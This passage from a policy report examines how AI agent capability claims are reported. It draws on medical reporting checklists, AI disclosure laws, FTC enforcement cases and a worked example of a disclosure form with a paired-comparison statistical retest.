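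The checklists also do not require a developer to explain **how it chose the headline result**. CONSORT and PREP-Eval both require researchers to state in advance what would count as success, but these rules apply only to the study and its report. NIST warns against overstated claims, but a developer could follow that advice and still pick the best of 20 accurate scores for its launch post. Medicine has a separate CONSORT checklist for abstracts because many doctors read nothing else, but AI has no equivalent for launch posts.

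A third omission is the **cost per completed task**, including failed attempts. The small audit scored whether papers reported costs, but none of the five checklists in the table has an item for this measure or requires a comparison with a simpler agent on the same budget. A vendor could therefore fill in every field and still report a lead that came from extra attempts.

Existing checklists only partly cover the **terms on which a validator worked**. ISED covers the evaluator's relationship with the developer, and *Audit Cards* covers access and the integrity of the process. Neither specifically mentions a developer's right to veto or redact the findings, a right Anthropic had when METR reviewed its August risk report.

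## Getting reporting rules followed

Adding the missing items to a checklist will help only if developers fill it in accurately. Medical researchers have had a standard checklist for trial reports since 1996, and they have tested several ways of getting authors to follow it.

### Whether checklists change reports

Much of the evidence compares journals that endorse CONSORT with journals that don't. *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012) summarises a Cochrane review of 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Endorsing journals had more complete reports on 25 of 27 measures. Five of those differences were significant at the 1% level, compared with the 0.3 or so expected by chance alone. Authors in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely (99% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.61) to explain how they kept recruiters from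 knowing which group the next patient would join, but no more likely to describe the treatments precisely.

None of the evaluations was randomised, so endorsing journals may simply attract more careful authors. Three of the review's authors also led the CONSORT group. "Endorsement" could mean as little as a recommendation in a journal's instructions to authors, and the reviewers could not tell whether editors checked compliance. All the journals in the COMPare project endorsed CONSORT, but most of their trial reports still had undeclared changes to outcomes.

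Randomised trials of specific methods provide stronger evidence:

- Hair, Macleod and colleagues (2019), in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance*, had the journal PLOS ONE ask authors of animal studies for a completed checklist.
- Hopewell, Boutron and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of a web-based tool (WebCONSORT) to improve the reporting*, gave authors at 46 journals an online tool that built a checklist for their type of trial.
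- Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*, emailed peer reviewers the ten most important items to check.
- Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, sent authors a template with the checklist items built in.
- Barnes, Boutron and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of an online writing aid tool for writing a randomized trial*, showed students detailed prompts while they wrote.
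- Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, had an expert check each manuscript and send its authors specific requests.

| Study | Manuscripts analysed | Completeness with the method | Completeness without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair and colleagues | 672 | None fully complete | None fully complete |
| Hopewell and colleagues | 197 | 51% of items | 47% of items |
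| Speich and colleagues, trial reports | 243 | 69% of items | 67% of items |
| Speich and colleagues, trial protocols | 178 | 46% of items | 46% of items |
| Struthers and colleagues | 37 | 57% of items | 50% of items |
| Barnes and colleagues | 41 | 7.1 out of 10 | 5.0 out of 10 |
| Blanco and colleagues | 24 | 7.0 out of 8 | 5.7 out of 8 |

Only the students' prompts and the expert check made a statistically significant difference to overall completeness. The template may have helped too, but only 37 of the 130 authors in that trial returned a manuscript. The students wrote in a supervised four-hour session, so their result may not apply to authors working alone.

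PLOS ONE told authors by email that their manuscript could not advance without a completed checklist. But the journal let it advance after a second unanswered request, and nobody compared the completed checklists with the papers. Full compliance was a strict standard, because a paper failed if it missed one detail. But even when Hair and colleagues examined the checklist's 38 parts separately, only the reporting of animal husbandry had improved, from 52% to 74% of papers.

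The trial of the expert check is the most informative of these because all 24 manuscripts came with a completed checklist. Even so, they adequately reported an average of only 4.6 of the eight core items before the check. Adjusted for each group's starting score, the expert's requests added 1.4 items (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.6). The trial was small and involved one expert at one journal. The journal rejected six manuscripts before revision, so Blanco and colleagues estimated their scores. The check took an average of 87 minutes per manuscript.

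A compulsory checklist can also improve reporting. Hair and colleagues cite research on ten Nature journals that made authors complete one at the first revision. Reporting improved at those journals compared with similar ones, though the research did not randomise manuscripts.

The 2025 revision of CONSORT (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, *CONSORT 2025 statement*) has 30 items, seven of them new. Authors now have to report their conflicts of interest, how others can get the data, how they looked for harms, and how they actually delivered both the treatment and the comparator. Under a revised item, they also have to report any outcome or analysis that was not planned in advance, and give the reason. The item on delivery would be valuable in agent reports because it would cover what happened in the rival system's runs.

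The 2025 statement strongly recommends that authors submit a completed checklist showing where the paper covers each item. It also acknowledges that nobody can prove that endorsement causes better reporting. The trials suggest that the checklist will do little to improve reporting unless somebody compares it with the paper.

### Why voluntary forms are filled in badly

Medical AI researchers already have their own checklist, CLAIM, for studies that apply AI to medical images. Kocak, Keles and Akinci D'Antonoli looked at how researchers use it, and the European Society of Radiology summarises their findings in *Self-reporting with checklists in AI research on medical imaging*. Of 118 papers that cited CLAIM, 12 (10%) supplied a completed checklist. Another 70 (59%) mentioned following it but gave no proof.

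The reviewers then compared the twelve completed checklists with the papers. On average, 81% of a checklist's claims were correct, with a range from 57% to 93%. The sample is small, and the error rate may be higher among other researchers, since those who publish a completed checklist are probably more careful than most.

Kocak, Ponsiglione and colleagues (2024), in *CLEAR guideline for radiomics*, found a similar problem with a checklist for studies that extract measurements from medical images. By the researchers' own account, there were three items that fewer than half of the papers met. Reviewers checked the papers and found 15 such items, most of them about open science, such as sharing data or code.

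Authors have little reason to fill in a reporting checklist carefully. They usually do it after the experiments are over, when it is too late to add a missing control. An honest "no" draws a reviewer's attention to a gap that a false "yes" would hide unless someone checked. Authors can also easily avoid a question by answering "not applicable". *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* describes checklists in which authors had marked important information about animal welfare as "not relevant".

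Some errors are unintentional. In the 2016 trial of the online tool, authors chose the wrong CONSORT extension or missed one they needed for nearly a quarter of the manuscripts.

Agent developers also choose whether to publish a form, and they have an incentive to describe a strong baseline and omit a weak one. If buyers assumed the worst about every omission, most developers would have to disclose. But a launch post has no blank fields to show what was left out, so buyers who don't already know what to look for will not notice that the budget is missing. A common form would make such omissions visible, provided that somebody with power over the developer required it.

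### Who could require a form

| Body | What it can withhold | Claims it can reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conferences and journals | Publication | Research papers | Launch posts and system cards don't need their approval |
| Leaderboards | A place in the ranking | Scores on their own benchmark | Developers can publish scores elsewhere |
| Buyers | The contract | Claims made to them | Small customers have little bargaining power, and the answers often stay private |
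| Insurers | Cover, or a lower premium | Claims about risks they insure | They have little interest in an exaggeration that causes no losses |
| Governments | Market access or money, through bans and fines | Whatever the law covers | Laws take years to write and need staff to enforce them |

Leaderboards could enforce reporting rules soonest. Their software can reject an entry that lacks the scaffold, the budget or the number of attempts, and their owners can demand transcripts to compare with the form. But an owner may hesitate to turn away a leading developer, because a leaderboard without the best-known models loses its readers. Several leaderboards using the same form would be in a stronger position to do so.

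Journals have been able to enforce reporting rules for decades but often have not. *Reporting Quality of Randomized Controlled Trials in Antineutrophil Cytoplasmic Autoantibody–Associated Vasculitis* notes that all the top kidney journals refer authors to CONSORT, but only one of the trials it reviewed included a completed checklist.

Large buyers and insurers can penalize false answers without waiting for a regulator. A buyer can make the reporting form part of the contract, so that a false entry is a breach. An insurer can often refuse to pay if the customer gave materially false information when applying. Public agencies could also publish the forms they receive, which would help customers too small to demand their own.

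Only governments can compel disclosure from a developer that doesn't need any of the others. So far, they have concentrated on catastrophic risks.

### What AI laws already require

| Rule | Start | Main requirements relevant to test reports |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | A report with each new frontier model; large developers also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk |
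| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Annual independent audits of large frontier developers |
| EU Code of Practice | Published July 2025 | A model report to the EU's AI Office for each model with systemic risk |

**California's SB 53** covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe the kind of information removed and explain why. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years.

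The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about a model's catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable under the circumstances. A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

The ban might cover even an accurate report of "no significant increase in risk" if the developer knew its test was too small to detect one. But the ban concerns catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It doesn't cover an exaggerated success rate or a false claim that an agent rarely deletes customers' files. The law also doesn't specify what a summary of test results must contain, so a developer could leave out the number of runs.

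**New York's RAISE Act** applies to frontier developers above the same revenue threshold. *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article by The Paypers, reports that the state has opened registration for these developers. The attorney general will be able to sue over missing reports and false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits address the weakness that the CLAIM study found in self-reporting. The public benefit will depend on how much access auditors get and how much of their findings they can publish.

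**The EU's Code of Practice** calls for the most detail about tests. A company that signs its safety chapter sends the AI Office a model report before release, with its evaluation results, its reasons for going ahead and any reports by outside evaluators. The report also includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which for an agent could be transcripts. Random selection stops the developer from sending only its best runs. Companies need to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

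The AI Act duties underlying the code bind providers whether or not they sign it. Providers that breach those duties risk fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026. Neither the Commission nor California has had its powers long enough to build an enforcement record, and the two other state laws have not taken effect.

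### Unsupported accuracy claims

Consumer-protection law covers ordinary capability claims by companies of any size. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising, including objective claims made without a reasonable basis.

Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In 2025, the FTC alleged that independent testing had found the tool 53% accurate on general text, and that its model had been trained to classify only academic writing. This resembles the subgroup problem in drug trials, because the company sold the tool for every kind of text when its model was suited to one. The final order bars Workado from making claims about the tool's effectiveness without competent and reliable evidence, which it must keep. Workado paid no fine, but a company that breaks such an order can owe more than $50,000 per violation.

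DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer.

A Texas case came closer to a reporting standard. Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospitals, had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. In a 2024 settlement, the company denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed that if it advertised such metrics, it would define them and explain how it had calculated them. With that information, a hospital can judge whether the company checked enough outputs to support the rate.

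These cases show that regulators can challenge an AI accuracy claim under existing law. However, each came after customers had seen the claim, and the companies were small. Unsupported numbers are also easier to challenge than accurate scores with a weak baseline. Enforcement priorities change as well. In December 2025, the FTC set aside an order it had finalised a year earlier against Rytr, an AI writing tool that could produce fake reviews.

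### A disclosure law without fines

The sponsors of many drug and device trials must post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of finishing. The FDA, the US medicines regulator, estimated in 2026 that 29.6% of the studies very likely to fall under this rule had no results there. An independent tracker gives the missing share as 21.5%, according to TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial*.

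Penalties can reach $10,000 a day, according to Clinical Leader's *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results* (2026). The FDA can impose them if a sponsor does not correct the problem within 30 days of a formal notice. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* reports that, by spring 2026, the agency had sent 232 preliminary notices since 2013 but only eight formal ones since 2021. A table in FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* lists eight recipients of formal notices and no penalty for any of them. TranspariMED, which campaigns for the publication of trial results, wrote that the agency had never imposed a fine.

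The FDA refused a petition to start fining sponsors, citing its discretion, but agreed to publish its preliminary notices (Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*). In October 2026 it sent further noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

TranspariMED blames slow enforcement on the way the law is written. FDA staff have to search each trial's files to find out whether the law covers it. In March 2026 the agency tried a cheaper approach and emailed more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that seemed to be overdue. TranspariMED's founder expects this to bring out hundreds of missing results, because similar reminders worked in Europe, but others wanted fines.

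The law may still have done some good, because roughly 70% of the studies in the FDA's estimate had results on the site. But sponsors have had little to fear from withholding embarrassing results, which are the ones doctors most need. A rule for agent claims should therefore depend on facts that anyone can see. If it applied to every published score on a listed benchmark, software could find the scores without anyone filing a form and automatically label the incomplete ones "incomplete", and a regulator could reserve its staff for investigating false entries.

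### Burden and box-ticking

One objection to mandatory forms is that they favour large companies, since a developer with a compliance department can handle the work more easily than a start-up with five employees. The state AI laws address this by applying most of their duties only to developers with over $500 million in revenue. That makes sense for catastrophic risk, but the same threshold for capability claims would exempt most small vendors, including Workado.

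A better way to limit the burden is to require disclosure but not extra tests. The developer's configuration files already contain most of the facts, such as the model version, the budget and the number of attempts. Repeated runs are expensive by comparison, since each extra run of a 500-task benchmark at $4 per task costs $2,000. A small vendor should be able to write "one run, no margin of error" and let buyers decide how much that matters. The form could also apply only to claims that the vendor advertises.

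The evidence better supports the other objection, that forms reward box-ticking. PLOS ONE collected hundreds of checklists, with almost no effect on the papers. A completed form can even do harm if buyers mistake it for a seal of approval.

The form's design can reduce this problem. People can easily answer "yes" to "Did you use a fair baseline?", but "How many hours did you spend tuning each system?" requires a number that somebody can compare with the logs. Requiring a link to evidence for each entry would also make false answers easier to catch.

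Somebody still has to check the forms, but not every one. If a leaderboard checked one form in ten at random, a developer that submitted ten false ones would have a 65% chance of having at least one checked (1 − 0.9¹⁰). At the pace of the expert in the trial by Blanco and colleagues, ten checks would take about 15 hours. Agent claims would probably take longer because the evidence includes transcripts, though language models could do some of the reading. *SPIRIT-CONSORT-ELM*, a 2026 project, is developing that approach for reports of clinical trials. The threat of a check would deter false entries only if the leaderboard also removed the score when it found one and said publicly why.

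## A disclosure form for agent claims, with a worked example

A leaderboard, buyer or regulator that wants to enforce reporting rules needs a form short enough for a small vendor to complete and a busy reader to use. The twelve fields proposed below combine items from existing checklists with some that those checklists leave out, such as the hours spent tuning the baseline. Nobody has tested the form on developers or readers.

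Seven fields are enough for a reader to interpret a one-sentence claim in a launch post. A full report covers all twelve so that others can check the claim. *Eval Factsheets* similarly divides its questions into mandatory and optional ones to limit the work.

| Field | What the developer writes | Fault it exposes | Needed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim | A sentence that a result could refute, and the other results considered for the headline | A vague boast, or the best of many scores | Sentence and report |
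| 2. System and budget | Model version, scaffold, tools, limits, dates of the runs, and any human help | A score from a different product than the one on sale | Sentence and report |
| 3. Registration | A link to the dated plan, and every departure from it | A main result chosen after the run | Report |
| 4. Tasks and exclusions | The number of tasks at the start; which ones the developer dropped, when and why | Failures removed from the count | Sentence and report |
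| 5. Primary metric | The formula, the grader and the number of attempts behind each success | "At least once in five tries" presented as ordinary success | Sentence and report |
| 6. All attempts | Every run, including crashes and earlier tests, with the successes for each task | Lucky runs and hidden failures | Report |
| 7. Baseline and its tuning | The rival's version, tools and budget; hours spent tuning each system | A rival set up to lose | Sentence and report |
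| 8. Scoring audit | Who read which transcripts, and how many marks they changed | Faulty tests and copied answers | Report |
| 9. Uncertainty | The difference, its 95% interval and the counts behind it | A lead that chance could explain | Sentence and report |
| 10. Cost | Cost per attempt and per solved task for both systems, including failures | A lead that comes from extra spending | Report |
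| 11. Validator's role and interests | Who checked, what they saw, who paid, and who could veto or redact | An "independent" check of selected evidence | Report, and the sentence if it mentions a check |
| 12. Limits and corrections | What the test did not cover; where to report errors; a log of changes | Conclusions that are too broad, and errors that stay in print | Report |

The run dates are necessary because providers sometimes give a new version an existing model name without announcing it, as Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out. The cost field needs figures for both systems because their scores may not show a difference in spending. In *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared format and repository for evaluation results, the choice of scaffold substantially changed the cost of running one agent benchmark without necessarily improving the scores.

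A developer with nothing to enter in a field should write "not done", "withheld" or "not applicable", and give the reason. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) includes sample reports on three models. The one for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, has "N.A" as the metric for six of its eleven benchmarks and in every safety field. A reader cannot tell from "N.A" whether the model's developer ran no safety tests, withheld the results or considered such tests irrelevant to this kind of model.

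Dhar and colleagues want developers to link to a form for submitting corrections, name the team that will respond, and publish their review criteria and deadlines.

### The original claim

Suppose a vendor sells an agent that fixes software bugs and advertises that it "resolves 90% of tickets, twice its rival, independently verified". Each ticket is a bug report, and it counts as resolved if the agent's fix passes hidden tests.

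The vendor ran the agent five times on each of 200 tickets and then dropped 20 of the tickets. The agent solved 162 of the remaining 180 (90%) in at least one of its five tries. The rival had one try at each ticket with its default tools and solved 81 of the 180 (45%). A reviewer paid by the vendor confirmed that the 162 fixes worked but never saw the failures, the dropped tickets or the rival's runs.

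The extra tries make the advertised 90% almost impossible to interpret, because it is compatible with very different success rates on a single try. If the agent solved the 162 tickets on every try, its single-try rate was also 90%. If it solved each of them only once, it succeeded in 162 of 900 tries, or 18%, far below the rival's 45%.

xAI published a comparison with a similar fault in 2025, according to Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy*. It reported a score of 93.3 for Grok 3 on a mathematics competition, while OpenAI's o3-mini had a reported score of 86.6. But xAI had given Grok 3 64 tries at each problem and counted its most common answer. With one try, Grok 3 scored 77.3. A customer can use this kind of voting, since it requires no answer key, but a fair comparison would give both models the same number of tries.

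Dropping tasks can be legitimate. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they do not run reliably on its computers. It publishes the reason and calculates that the omission could change a score by at most 3.2 points. OpenAI used 477 of the 500 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the vendor dropped its 20 tickets after seeing the results and gave no reason. If the agent failed all 20, it solved 81% of the full set.

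### The fair retest

In the retest, each agent gets one try at each of the 200 tickets, with the same tools and budget. The vendor's agent solves 118 (59%) and the rival solves 104 (52%). These scores are invented and do not represent current agents. By September 2026, the best model on Vals AI's SWE-bench Verified leaderboard had reached 97%.

| | Rival solves the ticket | Rival fails |
|---|---|---|
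| **Vendor's agent solves the ticket** | 84 | 34 |
| **Vendor's agent fails** | 20 | 62 |

The lead comes entirely from the 54 tickets on which the agents differ. It is (34 − 20)/200 = 0.07, or 7 percentage points. Miller's formula for paired results gives the standard error:

√[((34 + 20)/200 − 0.07²)/199] = 0.0365

The 95% interval is 7 ± 1.96 × 3.65 points, or −0.2 to +14.2. Ignoring the pairing would give −2.7 to +16.7.

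The McNemar test, a standard significance test for paired yes-or-no results, uses the same two counts. *Biostatistics*, an article on such tables, applies it to patients' walking distance before and after surgery. In the worked example, the test statistic is (34 − 20)²/(34 + 20) = 3.63, so P = 0.057. The mid-P version gives 0.058. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compares the mid-P version with four others by calculating every possible outcome, and recommends it over the traditional exact test.

 

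If the vendor's agent had solved one more ticket that the other agent did not, P would have been 0.043 and the whole interval would have been above zero. The two results are therefore nearly the same evidence. But before the retest, the vendor had registered a rule that its claim would stand only if the whole interval was above zero, so it has to report that the claim failed. It can then plan a larger test. If the agents disagree as often as they did here, about 430 tickets would give an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 7 points.

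An honest sentence for the launch post would be:

> "Our Agent 2.1 solved 59% of 200 bug tickets, and Rival 5.0 solved 52%. Both had one try at each ticket, the same tools and a $5 limit. The 7-point lead (95% interval −0.2 to +14.2) could be due to chance. A reviewer we paid checked all 400 runs."

Software can draft much of this. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free tool that turns a table of per-task results into a sentence giving the difference, interval, P-value and number of tasks. The tool also helps with rankings. When Chandrahas reanalysed nine models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

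The table fills in the form for both tests, with invented details where the example needs them.

| Field | Original test | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "Resolves 90% of tickets, twice its rival" | Agent 2.1 solves more of these tickets than Rival 5.0: not confirmed |
| System and budget | Agent 2.1 with all its tools; five tries at up to $5 each; no human help | Agent 2.1 with a command line and editor; one try at up to $5; run on 2–3 November; no human help |
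| Registration | Not done | Plan filed on 26 October; no departures |
| Tasks and exclusions | 200 tickets; 20 dropped after the run; no reason recorded | 200 tickets from 40 Python projects; none dropped |
| Primary metric | Solved at least once in five tries, by hidden tests | Solved in one try, by the same tests |
| All attempts | 1,000 by the agent, 200 by the rival; successes per ticket withheld | 200 by each agent, with crashes counted as failures; earlier test disclosed |
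| Baseline and its tuning | Rival 5.0, default tools, one try; no tuning, against 60 hours for Agent 2.1 | Rival 5.0, same tools and limit; 8 more hours of tuning for Agent 2.1 and 68 for the rival |
| Scoring audit | Reviewer checked the 162 successes | Reviewer read all 400 transcripts and changed three marks, which the counts include |
| Uncertainty | Not done | +7 points (−0.2 to +14.2); counts of 84, 34, 20 and 62 |
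| Cost | $3 per try, or $15 per ticket; rival's cost not recorded | $5.08 per solved ticket; rival $4.81 |
| Validator's role and interests | Paid by the vendor; saw only successes | Same reviewer, still paid; saw every run and could publish freely |
| Limits and corrections | None stated | Python only; related tickets may widen the interval; the vendor had run these tickets before; replies to error reports within 14 days |

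### How to use the form in ten minutes

A buyer considering the original claim could work through the completed form in this order:

1. Spend two minutes on the tasks. The test started with 200 tickets, but the score covers 180. Counting the missing 20 as failures for the agent and successes for the rival gives the worst case, 81% against 50.5%.
2. Spend two minutes comparing the tries, tools and budgets. The agent had five tries and the rival had one, so the buyer can disregard "twice its rival".
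3. Spend one minute on the validator. The reviewer saw only successes, so the buyer can disregard "independently verified" as well.
4. Spend two minutes on the uncertainty. If the developer gives no interval, the margin of error for the difference between two scores on *n* independent tasks is at most about 1.4/√*n*, or 10 points for 200 tickets. The advertised lead of 45 points is much larger, so chance is not the main problem here.
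5. Spend one minute on the registration, comparing its date and main outcome with the claim. This vendor registered nothing.
6. Spend the last two minutes on cost and limits, and consider whether the tickets resemble the buyer's own.

After the second step, the most useful question to ask the vendor is how many tickets each agent solved on its first try. A buyer who receives no form can send the vendor the seven fields for a one-sentence claim and should treat the comparison as unsupported until the vendor answers.

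The same buyer would learn from the retest's form that the agents cost about the same per solved ticket and that neither has a clear lead. The buyer could then choose based on price, support or a trial on their own tickets.

Leaderboards can speed up some of these checks. The default view on SWE-bench's site compares models in a single scaffold, and the site marks entries that its team ran or checked. *Evaluation Cards* has a summary view for readers with little time that gives each benchmark's purpose, main caveat and intended use in plain language. Feedback in interviews with 12 evaluators, engineers and policy staff was generally positive, but systematic usability tests are still to come. The ten-minute estimate for this form is also untested.

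### Confidential fields

The vendor can complete most of the form without disclosing its tickets, prompts or scaffold code. Anyone can recalculate the interval from the four retest counts, which contain no information about individual tickets. For tasks with partial credit, Miller shows that the two standard errors and the correlation between the agents' scores are enough to calculate the interval. A vendor has no comparable reason to hide the number of dropped tasks, the number of tries or who paid the reviewer.

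A drug company that wants to redact commercial information from a published trial report has to justify each redaction, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Clinical data publication*. The agency reviews the proposal to check whether the information is really confidential. Any redaction appears as a black box with a red label, so readers know that something is missing.

Few redactions remain after this process. In a presentation on 46 Covid-19 procedures, the European Medicines Agency reported that companies proposed commercial redactions in seven and that it accepted them in three. It rejected proposals when the information was already public or the company had not justified the redaction well enough. Pink Sheet's *EMA Rejects 76% Of Requests To Label Info In Clinical Reports* describes a similarly high rejection rate under the agency's wider publication policy.

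Agent vendors have no such agency to convince. An entry marked "withheld" should therefore give the reason and name any outsider who has seen the material. The claim should be weaker when fewer people can check it, as with the disclosure tiers proposed for safety evidence.

### The cost of completing it

Developers have often ignored documentation that they must fill in by hand. *Evaluation Cards* attributes this partly to duplicated work, since much of the information already belongs in model reports.

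Software can fill in the system, attempts and cost fields from the logs. Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote additions of about 30 lines each for two open-source scaffolds, which save a file with these details after every run. Once a team has installed one, each record takes almost no extra work. The records also help the team, which may need to reconstruct last month's settings. But Moghadasi and Ghaderi's checking program detects only missing entries and entries of the wrong type, so it would accept an impossible temperature of 999.

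People still have to explain the exclusions, describe the validator's interests and state the limits. These entries should take hours rather than weeks if the developer keeps notes during the test.

The fair retest takes 400 runs, compared with 1,200 for the original. At an average of $3 per run for the vendor's agent and $2.50 for the rival, the retest costs $1,100, while the vendor's five tries alone cost $3,000. Tuning the rival properly and paying someone to read the transcripts will probably cost more than the retest runs.

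### Frauds that the form would miss

A vendor can lie in every field of the form. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged the former chief executive of Nate, a shopping app, with defrauding investors who had put in more than $40 million. They allege that the company claimed to complete purchases with AI when hundreds of contractors were doing so by hand, and that its automation rate was effectively zero. According to *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, he restricted access to the automation figures and called them a "trade secret". The office notes that he is presumed innocent.

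A company that used contractors to do some of the agent's tasks could still write "no human help" on the form, and its results would look excellent. To detect this, a reviewer would have to compare the number of completed tasks with the company's records of model use and its payments to contractors.

The form also would not detect invented logs, a plan registered after a private test, or an agent trained on the test tickets. A buyer can guard against some of these problems by trying the agent on new tickets, say 30 that resemble the vendor's. An agent that solves 90% of such tickets has less than a 1% chance of solving fewer than 23 of the 30, while one that solves 59% has only about a 3% chance of solving 23 or more. This trial would expose an invented score, but it would not reveal whether contractors were secretly doing the agent's work.

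Moghadasi and Ghaderi warn that a fully disclosed test can still use the wrong benchmark or a contaminated one. But in their audit of twelve papers, they found omissions and no false statements, and a form is well suited to exposing omissions.

When a vendor lies deliberately, the form is mainly useful as evidence. A court can check entries such as "no human help" and "none dropped" against the logs, while a claim like "twice its rival" leaves room for argument. Agent vendors should therefore sign and date the form before publishing the claim, and keep the logs that support each entry, as the FTC requires Workado to keep its evidence.
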